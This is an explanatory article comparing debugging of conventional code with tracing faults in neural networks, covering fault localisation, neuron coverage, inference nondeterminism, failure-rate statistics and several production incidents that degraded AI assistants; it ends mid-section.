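# Debugging a Neural Network: How It Differs from Debugging If-Then Software, and How Faults Are Traced to Training Data and Attention

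## How a program and a neural network each reach a decision

Debugging means finding out why software behaves wrongly and fixing it. For most of the history of computing, software was a list of instructions that somebody had written, and the fault was somewhere in that list. A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, and no programmer writes the rule by which it decides. The numbers it multiplies by come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

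A failure is a wrong output or behaviour that someone observes. A fault is whatever causes the failure and could be changed to remove it. In ordinary software, the fault is usually a piece of code. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) uses the definition from the engineering body IEEE, which describes a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. In a neural network, the fault may instead be a training example or a group of learned numbers, so the first, broader definition is more useful.

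Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes four steps from a fault to a failure. A programmer writes the fault, some input makes the program execute it, the execution leaves a wrong value in the program's memory, and that value reaches the output, where somebody can notice it. A fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure if the faulty line never runs or a later step overwrites the wrong value.

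### The decision as code

Take a car that has to decide whether to brake. Its camera system has already reduced the scene to two facts, whether there is an obstacle ahead and whether the sky is bright. Perhaps because glare had caused false alarms, a programmer wrote this:

```
1  if the sky is bright:
2      do not brake
3  else if there is an obstacle:
4      brake
```

Under a dull sky the program works. With an obstacle under a bright sky, the car drives on.

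To find out why, an engineer sets a breakpoint on line 1 and gives the program the same two facts again. A breakpoint makes a program stop whenever it reaches a chosen point, according to the manual for GDB, the debugger from the free-software project GNU. While the program is stopped, the engineer reads its variables. Both facts are correct, so the camera is not at fault. The engineer then runs the program one statement at a time. The condition on line 1 is true, so line 2 runs and the program ends without running lines 3 and 4. The sequence of statements and branches that a program follows for one input is its execution path. Here, the path shows the engineer that the tests are in the wrong order, because the program tests for the sky before it tests for the obstacle.

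The engineer swaps the two branches, so that the program checks for an obstacle first, and reruns it on all four combinations of the two facts. It now brakes only in the two cases with an obstacle. The rerun also confirms the cause of the failure. According to Zeller, an engineer can suspect a cause from watching a program run, but can prove it only with a change that makes the failure disappear. Programs suit this kind of proof unusually well because an engineer can repeat a run as often as needed and change one thing at a time.

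The first debugging tool with breakpoints dates from around 1960. De Souza and colleagues surveyed research up to 2017 and found that most developers still relied on breakpoints and on statements that print a variable's value.

### Tools that automate the search

Four lines fit on a screen. A large program may have hundreds of thousands, and researchers have automated parts of the search through them.

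Program slicing reduces the amount of code an engineer has to read. The engineer picks a variable and a place in the program, and an algorithm deletes the statements it can determine have no effect on the variable's value there. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) gives a method that works backwards from that place. In a slice on Z, if the program computes Y from X and then Z from Y, both statements stay, along with the conditions that determine whether they run. A slice on the brake command would drop the code for the radio. A slice may also keep unnecessary statements, because no algorithm can find the smallest slice for every program. Doing so would require determining whether any given stretch of code ever finishes running, which is known to be an unsolvable problem. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Programmers use slices when debugging*, Weiser found that people working on unfamiliar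 code routinely pick out such scattered, related statements without a slicing tool.

Delta debugging works on the differences between a run that fails and a run that does not. These may be lines of input, user actions or edits to the code. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, split the differences into two halves and test each half alone. If one half still produces the failure, the search continues inside it. If neither does, the algorithm divides the differences into four parts, then eight, and tests each part as well as everything except that part. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure vanish. Printing one web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and 57 automatic test runs cut the page from 896 lines to the single line responsible. In another trial, the algorithm found the one harmful edit among 8,721 in a new version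 of GDB after 470 tests, or 97 once the researchers had grouped the edits by function.

When changes have a known order, as successive versions of a program do, an engineer can find the faulty one by bisection. The engineer picks one version that worked and one that fails, then tests the version halfway between them. Each test rules out half the remaining range. Git, which stores the version history of code, has a command for this, and its manual gives an example in which 675 remaining versions take roughly ten steps. A script can run the tests unattended. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Bisecting a regression*, a single wrong result misdirects the rest of the search, and a sensible last step is to undo the suspect change in the newest version and see whether the failure goes away.

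Spectrum-based fault localisation draws on the tests that a project already has. It records which lines each test runs, and it gives a high score to lines that failing tests run and passing tests mostly skip. One common formula, Tarantula, appears in Kapugama (2026), in *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*. It takes the share of failing tests that run a line and divides it by the sum of that share and the share of passing tests that run it. The original braking program has four possible tests, of which one fails:

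| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 |

Line 2 ranks first. The car's wrong decision happens there, but the line itself is correct. The fault is that the test on line 1 comes before the test on line 3. Near misses like this are common in real code. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, applied five such formulas to 310 real bugs in Python programs. A line changed in the developers' fix ranked first for 15.3% of the bugs and in the top ten for 47.3%. A ranking model trained on bugs from other projects did better, at 29.0% and 67.9%. The task is hard partly because there is little evidence to work from, as 72% of the bugs had only one failing test.

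Language models can also do some of this work. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, gave Java source code to four models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the faulty lines. The models often identified some of the lines but not all of them. Finding a fault in ordinary code can be slow and uncertain, but once it is found, there is code to correct.

### The same decision as a network

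Tesla has replaced a large amount of hand-written code for driving decisions with a neural network. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software uses a single network for city streets, according to release notes quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Issues Sales Warning Amid Arrival of Latest Full Self-Driving Version*. The notes say the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla made the same change for highway driving in September 2024.

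A much smaller network can make the braking decision, and a reader can check it by hand. It has two inputs. The first, x1, is 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there is none; the second, x2, is 1 if the sky is bright and 0 if it is dull. Two intermediate quantities, the hidden units h1 and h2, feed a final score s:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

s = h1 − h2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The car brakes if s is greater than 0.5.

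An obstacle under a dull sky gives the input (1, 0). This makes h1 = ReLU(2 − 0) = 2 and h2 = ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so s = 2 and the car brakes. An obstacle under a bright sky gives the input (1, 1). This makes h1 = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and h2 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so s = 0 and the car does not brake. The two inputs without an obstacle also give s = 0. The network therefore makes the same four decisions as the faulty program, including the failure to brake for an obstacle under a bright sky.

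The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. This network has nine, counting the constants that are zero: 2, −1 and 0 in the first hidden unit; 1, 1 and −1 in the second; and 1, −1 and 0 in the score. The parameters stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes for one input, such as h1 = 2 for the obstacle under a dull sky.

None of the nine parameters is an instruction to ignore obstacles when the sky is bright. Brightening the sky lowers h1 from 2 to 1 and raises h2 from 0 to 1, and each change lowers the score by one point. Either change alone would have left s at 1, and the car would have braked, but the two together caused the failure. The computer also evaluates the same three formulas in the same order for every input, so an engineer learns little from following the execution path.

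### How training sets the parameters

Training uses labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Here the desired score is 2 for an example labelled "brake" and 0 for one labelled "do not brake", and the loss on each example is the square of the difference between the actual and desired scores. Suppose the training set contains each of the four situations once, and the obstacle under a bright sky is labelled "do not brake". The network above then has zero loss on all four examples, so training leaves it unchanged.

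Correcting the label changes the desired score for (1, 1) to 2. The network still gives 0, so the loss on that example rises from 0 to (0 − 2)² = 4. Training lowers the loss using the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Here the gradient is −4 for the three parameters in the first hidden unit and the three in the score, and +4 for the three in the second hidden unit. A negative value means raising the parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

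With a step of 0.025 times the gradient, six parameters go up by 0.1 and three go down by 0.1:

h1 = ReLU(2.1·x1 − 0.9·x2 + 0.1)

h2 = ReLU(0.9·x1 + 0.9·x2 − 1.1)

s = 1.1·h1 − 0.9·h2 + 0.1

For the obstacle under a bright sky, h1 is now 1.3 and h2 is 0.7. The score is 0.9, and the car brakes. The other three scores shift a little, to 2.52, 0.21 and 0.1, without changing any decision. Further steps would bring all four closer to their targets.

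This one step removed the failure by moving all nine parameters by the same amount, but changing just one parameter would also have worked. Either raising the original 2 in the first hidden unit to 3 or lowering the constant in the second unit from −1 to −2 gives a score of 1 for the obstacle under a bright sky. The arithmetic gives no reason to call any one of these numbers the mistake, whereas anyone who looks at the mislabelled example can easily see that its label is wrong.

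Large language models learn by the same procedure. Their examples are stretches of text, and during the main phase of training the loss is larger when the model gave less probability to the piece of text that came next. Most of them are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different positions in the text. The main difference from the braking network is size. Among the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba released in November 2024, has 32.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, released the following month, has 671 billion. OpenAI and Google did not disclose the sizes of their models. Reading DeepSeek-V3's parameters at one per second would take about 21,000 years, and a reader would learn as little from any single one as from the 2 or the −1 in the braking network.

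## Why following the execution path does not find a network's fault

Even without a written rule, a network's parameters could count as a different kind of program. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised this view in 2017. *Wasted large language models* (2026) summarises it by calling ordinary code "Software 1.0" and a neural network "Software 2.0", with its weights as the instructions. According to *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026), an early hypothesis was that weights would replace written logic entirely, but a hybrid emerged in which language models write ordinary code. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) counts source code, weights and prompts among the parts of a modern system.

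If weights are a program, an engineer might hope to debug them like one, by following a run to the step that went wrong. The braking network is small enough to try this on.

### Nearly the same path for every input

In the if-then program, the path led the engineer to the faulty test, but the braking network runs the same three formulas for every input. Larger networks behave similarly. *DeepXplore*, a testing framework that Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. For most of the systems it examined, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Some large language models, including DeepSeek-V3, send each piece of text through only some of their parameters, but the route depends on numbers that training also sets.

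The nearest thing to a branch in the braking network is a ReLU unit. It is on when it passes a positive number forward and off when its output is zero. To see how much the on-off pattern reveals, suppose the camera reports brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of as a yes or no:

| Obstacle (x1) | Brightness (x2) | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | 2 | brake |
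| 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 (on) | 0.2 (on) | 1.6 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | 0 | do not brake |

The last two rows have the same pattern but opposite decisions. With an obstacle ahead, both units are on at every brightness above 0, and the score is 2 − 2·x2. The car stops braking once the brightness reaches 0.75, but neither unit switches at that point, so an engineer who logged only the switches would miss the change.

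Two units allow four patterns, and n units allow up to 2^n. One of the digit-reading networks that Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) studied in *DeepFault* has 150 hidden units of a similar kind, which allow up to about 10^45 patterns, while the dataset of handwritten digits has 70,000 images. A program with n separate if-statements in a row can also have 2^n paths, so the number alone does not distinguish networks from such programs. But a programmer wrote each condition in the program for a reason, and an engineer can check the condition against that reason. Training produced the condition that switches on h2, x1 + x2 > 1, and nobody wrote down what it was for. In a large network, the corresponding condition may depend on a weighted sum of thousands of activations.

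### Two repairs that disagree

Zeller tests for a cause by finding a change that makes the failure disappear. Many changes to the braking network do this. For example, we could raise the weight of the sky in h1 from −1 to 0, so that brightness no longer lowers h1, or raise the weight of h2 in the score from −1 to 0, which removes h2 from the decision. Either change gives the obstacle under a bright sky a score of 1, and the car brakes.

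| Input (x1, x2) | Original score | After the repair to h1 | After the repair to h2's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 1) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two repaired networks give identical scores on the four original situations, so tests built from those situations can't distinguish them. Their outputs can differ when the camera is less certain. Suppose x1 = 0.6, meaning that the camera is 60% confident of an obstacle. Under a bright sky, the network with the repaired h1 brakes and the other drives on, because the first needs a confidence above 0.5 to brake and the second needs one above 0.75. An engineer who tested only the original failure would have chosen between these two thresholds without knowing it.

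The if-then program also has more than one repair. Instead of swapping the branches, the engineer could change line 1 to "if the sky is bright and there is no obstacle". Anyone who reads both versions can work out that they give the same output for every input. Nobody can compare two repairs to a network with billions of parameters by reading them.

Repairs can also affect inputs that have nothing in common with the failure. The earlier training step moved every parameter by 0.1. A step three times as large moves each of them by 0.3:

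h1 = ReLU(2.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 + 0.3)

h2 = ReLU(0.7·x1 + 0.7·x2 − 1.3)

s = 1.3·h1 − 0.7·h2 + 0.3

The obstacle under a bright sky now scores 2.7, so the original failure is gone. But an empty road under a dull sky, which shares neither feature with the corrected example, now gives h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0 and s = 0.69, and the car brakes. More training would probably remove this new failure because the empty road is in the training set, but it would not directly correct a failure on an input outside that set.

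In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers called this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies to whole systems as well as single parameters. If the typical values of one input change, or if engineers add or remove an input, training may change how much the model relies on all the others. They also apply the principle to learning settings and the choice of data. After retraining a model to fix a fault, an engineer therefore has to test the cases that used to work as well as the one that failed.

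### What is missing from the finished network

When the engineer stopped the if-then program, they could compare each variable with its correct value. The braking network has no such value for h2. Everyone can agree that the car should have braked, but nobody specified what h2 should be for that to happen.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why this is the usual situation. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, engineers refine a general requirement into low-level requirements, which a programmer can turn into code without further information, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Engineers can rarely do this for a requirement such as recognising obstacles in a city. If they could break it down that precisely, they could program it by hand, and they use a network because attempts to do so have failed.

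Aravantinos and Diehl also point out that nobody can expect a network to pass 100% of its tests. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) conclude in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* that a wrong classification does not necessarily mean there is a bug. The network may be as accurate as its data and design allow. Before looking for a fault, an engineer has to judge whether a failure is part of a pattern worth correcting or falls within the error rate the designers accepted.

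The cause of a fault may also be missing from the network. When ordinary software fails because of a faulty line of code, that line is still in the program. The wrong label that led to the original braking network is not in its nine parameters, and a network with the same nine numbers typed in by hand would behave identically. Many language models are also trained with rewards, which are scores for their responses. The finished model does not contain the rule that assigned the scores, so if the reward was badly designed, there is no faulty line in the model to find.

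Sculley and colleagues describe a failure caused by correcting an error. A model learns from a signal that another system supplies, and because the signal is slightly wrong throughout training, the model's parameters adapt to the error. Later, somebody corrects the signal without telling the model's owners, and the predictions suddenly change. An engineer who inspects the failing run finds a correct input and an unchanged network, so only the history of the signal can explain the failure.

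### Code coverage and suspiciousness scores for neurons

Software researchers have tried to adapt their existing tools to networks. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (single units such as h1) that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. The random inputs that ran all of the code activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, which suggested that ordinary tests left most of a network's behaviour unexplored.

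The framework takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to alter an input step by step until the networks disagree and new neurons become active. Disagreement means at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input. This method found thousands of errors across 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right into the guardrail for a slightly darker version.

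Those errors were real, but they do not show that coverage led to their discovery. On the braking network, one test with an obstacle and a brightness of 0.2 activates both hidden neurons, which gives full coverage of the hidden layer. The car brakes correctly in that test, so the failure under a bright sky goes undetected. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes probably came from deliberately searching for misleading inputs, and that high coverage contributed little.

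Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks by making small changes to images to cause errors, and they added a term that favoured higher coverage. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the number of errors found in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Image sets with higher coverage also tended to be less natural. The team does not call coverage useless, and notes that researchers have similar doubts about ordinary code coverage.

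Later measures use more information than a single threshold, but they have other problems. One leading measure, NLC, tracks how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give an example with one neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so extra testing reduces the measured coverage. To avoid this, NLC's designers counted a test only if it raised the total, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so an engineer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

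*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of errors on coverage in language models from the effect of new inputs. It compared altered texts that left the model's answer intact with similarly altered texts that made it wrong. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones. Coverage worked better as a measure of how varied a set of tests is. It responds to new inputs whether or not the model handles them correctly.

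Suspiciousness scores, which rank lines of code by how often failing tests run them, have a neuron version too. Eniser and colleagues count how often each hidden neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong, then apply formulas such as Tarantula. On the four original braking tests, the result is:

| Hidden unit | Failing tests in which it is on | Passing tests in which it is on | Tarantula score |
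|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.75 |
| h2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

h2 gets the highest possible score. Yet the repair to h1 removes the failure while leaving h2 untouched, and the wrong label affected the parameters of both. The score picks out a unit that is active during the failure, which is weaker than picking out a fault.

Eniser and colleagues tested their rankings by slightly altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of a network's most suspicious neurons. In one digit-reading network, targeting the ten highest-ranked neurons reduced accuracy on the altered images to between 20% and 23%, depending on the formula, while targeting ten random neurons left it at 75%. The highest-ranked neurons therefore had a strong effect on the output. On networks that classify small photographs, one of the three formulas, D*, did no better than random selection, and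 the neurons it ranked as suspicious were in different layers from those picked by the Tarantula formula.

None of the study's six research questions was whether changing the suspicious neurons' weights would correct the original mistakes. Eniser and colleagues themselves say that finding a single defective neuron has limited value, because the output combines the effects of many. Hashemifar and colleagues extended the method to chains of neurons across layers and reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for *DeepFault*. Their evidence also came partly from newly generated misleading inputs, which can show that a neuron can cause errors but not that changing it would correct them.

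### Large programs are opaque too

An engineer who maintains a large codebase might object that this contrast makes ordinary software seem easier to debug than it is. Sculley and colleagues describe data-preparation code that has grown into a tangle of steps, and code from abandoned experiments that remains as branches in working systems. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Smytzek and Zeller's experiment showed that automated tools do not always help either.

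In some ways a network is easier to study than a program. An engineer with access to it can record every activation in a run, change one number and run it again, although some systems introduce small random differences between runs. Gradients also show how a small change in an input would affect the output. For the obstacle under a bright sky, the gradient of the braking network's score with respect to brightness is −2, so lowering the brightness from 1 to 0.99 raises the score from 0 to 0.02. An if-then program that treats the sky as either bright or dull does not show whether a small change in brightness would bring it closer to a different decision.

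Researchers can also write and edit weights directly. *Bench the Weights* (2026) notes that people have compiled programs into transformer weights by hand, and that small, targeted updates can change the information stored in a network. It sets AI agents 42 debugging problems, using public networks with 1 million to 230 million parameters. In each network, another agent has planted two or three bugs that change at most 3% of the weights. These bugs have a location because the agent altered particular weights, and the original network supplies the correct values. The braking network's fault has no such location because the wrong label shaped all nine parameters together, and no earlier, correct version of the network exists.

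So the objection is right that an engineer who has a network's weights can see everything the network computes. But it is hard to get from that complete record to an explanation, and practitioners report the same problem. Zohra and Johnson (2025) found in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* that existing tools mostly help people build and train networks. These tools can flag a symptom, such as a shift in the data, but often give little help in finding its cause.

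The interviewees checked the dimensions of their data by hand, printed intermediate values and wrote their own scripts to log failures. They wanted tools that would suggest what to try next, and tutorials on what goes wrong with messy, real data. They doubted that full automation could handle the deeper problems. The study is preliminary, with four interviews so far, all with academic researchers, so it cannot show how common these experiences are.

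One interviewee's model was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group. The interviewee noticed the pattern in the results, found more datasets with many such names and retrained the model. The account mentions no search for a responsible neuron.

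## Reproducing the failure and ruling out ordinary bugs

A neural network runs inside ordinary software, which prepares its input, sends the request to a server and turns the resulting numbers into an answer. A bug in that software can look like a fault in the network, and it is usually easier to find and fix. An engineer therefore reproduces the failure first, then checks the surrounding software before suspecting the network.

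### Recording the failing run

For a language model, the engineer needs to save the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the random seed. The prompt has to include everything the model received, such as earlier messages and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. The settings and seed matter because the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens, and the seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

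The record should also cover settings the user never chose, because a changed default can alter the program's behavior while the model version stays the same. On March 4, 2026, the AI company Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium, so the model spent less time thinking before it answered. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon said Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most of them had kept the new default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

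Hardware can also affect a model's output. In autumn 2025, users of OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, complained that it was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how the Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had run it. The team tested each type of hardware, found that some older machines gave slightly worse results, and stopped using them.

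### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often gives different answers, although the software always takes the most probable token and the seed should make no difference. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended just before Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

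The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

One user's answer from a model can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server groups requests from several users into a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The routines on the server's graphics chips (GPUs) divide up additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. Many people instead blame the GPU itself, because it does many additions in parallel and they may finish in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result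 each time.

The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, rounding can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running language models on servers, have both adopted the method. In one of the paper's tests, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed the whole batch by 56%.

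Answers can also vary because servers often save their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text, which changes how many tokens the model processes at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this effect by sending requests one at a time to keep the batch size constant, and found that the answers could still differ. Fixing the seed does not prevent variation from either source because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the random draw but not the arithmetic that produces the probabilities.

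An engineer who replays a failing prompt and gets a good answer can't conclude that the failure is gone. If the engineer controls the server, running the model in a repeatable mode helps, although it may hide a bug that appears only at certain batch sizes. Otherwise, the engineer has to run the prompt many times and count the failures.

### Measuring a failure rate

Suppose an assistant used to fail in 2% of runs, and an engineer suspects that a new version fails in 5%. Twenty runs are too few to tell, because a version with a 5% failure rate has a 36% chance of not failing in any of them (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A hundred runs of each version are also too few. The 2% version has about a 5% chance of failing five or more times, and the 5% version has about a 12% chance of failing two or fewer times.

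The number of runs needed depends on how much the measured rates vary by chance. For a true failure rate p and n runs, the measured rate typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is called the standard error. For the difference between the two versions, with n runs of each, the standard error is:

√((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95)/n) = √(0.0671/n)

With 100 runs of each version, this comes to 2.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 3-point gap the engineer is looking for.

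A common rule is to accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only about 5% of the time. If the engineer also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the gap has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 × √(0.0671/n) and solving for n gives:

n = 0.0671 × (2.8/0.03)² ≈ 585

So the engineer needs about 585 runs of each version. Larger gaps require far fewer. For example, roughly 45 runs of each would be enough to distinguish 2% from 20%.

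The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If a prompt failed 5% of the time before the repair and still does, the probability of a streak of clean runs falls below 5% only at 59 runs. Those runs test only one prompt, so to measure how often the assistant fails on a kind of request, the engineer also has to vary the wording and details.

### Shrinking the failing input

Delta debugging can shorten a prompt, just as it can shorten a web page or a list of code changes. Because a model may fail only some of the time, the engineer has to run each shortened prompt several times to see whether the failure remains.

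Testing shortened prompts is practical when the failure is frequent. Suppose the full prompt fails 60% of the time, and removing an essential part lowers the rate to 5%. The engineer could run each shortened prompt ten times and count it as still failing if at least three runs fail. This rule would be wrong only about 1% of the time in either case. If the full prompt failed in 5% of runs and the shortened one in 2%, testing each deletion would take hundreds of runs, so it is better to look first for a version of the prompt that fails more often.

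Anthropic used a simpler form of this method on Claude Code's system prompt. On April 16, 2026, it added an instruction to keep final responses under 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write even less between actions. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a wider set of tests. In one test, the new instruction lowered performance by 3% for two models, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

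The instruction caused the problem in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time therefore requires caution, because a failure may depend on two parts of the input together. In the braking network, for example, removing either the obstacle or the bright sky makes the failure disappear, so neither causes it alone. The engineer should also read the model's answers to the shortened prompt, because deleting an important instruction can create a new failure that looks like the old one.

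Engineers can also shrink the surrounding system. Early in the Codex investigation, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on and off, to reduce the number of possible causes.

### Checking the software around the model

When a failure occurs reliably or at a known rate, the engineer can follow a request through the software, first checking whether the model received the text it should have. Tibo reports that the Codex team compared the tokens reaching the model across several months of software versions. The team found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools and concluded that they did no harm.

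A more serious bug affected Claude Code from March 26, 2026. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

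The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for the company's engineers to reproduce. They needed more than a week to confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. Developers who called the model directly, without Claude Code, did not have the problem. Comparing the product with direct calls to the same model is therefore a quick way to narrow the search.

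The next check is the code that turns the model's probabilities into text. Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. The team traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens the software may choose so that the output fits a required format. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that answers got worse when the software repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more text. It found no single large fault behind the complaints, and blamed small bugs combined with changes in how people used the product.

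### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. At first the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints were frequent enough that the company started an investigation, which uncovered three separate bugs. Anthropic describes the episode in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

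The first bug was in routing. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. On August 29, a routine change to how the system distributed requests increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

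The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on August 25 on its TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. The bug affected three models and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes discarded the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. They later found that the model computed its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could therefore produce different results for which token was the most probable.

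On August 26, 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed this disagreement and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

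Together, the three bugs looked like a general decline in quality. They affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints contradicted each other. Anthropic's standard tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

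Engineers eventually told the bugs apart by specific details. Unexpected characters pointed to the software that generates tokens, and Anthropic reversed the faulty configuration on September 2. It corrected the routing on September 4, although the fix took longer to reach every platform. Engineers first saw the third bug in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and then recognised matching complaints about Claude Opus 3. They also wrote a short program that reproduced the error on a TPU but gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which was strong evidence of a fault in the TPU code. They never reproduced this bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, lists the incident as resolved on September 17.

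None of the three bugs was in a model's parameters, so a search through the training data would not have found them. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added tests for unexpected characters. It also decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing error would show up.

### Checking the training program

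If the failure occurs on every server and in direct calls to the model, the engineer can examine how the model was trained. The cause may be the training data or the rewards, but it may also be an ordinary bug in the training program.

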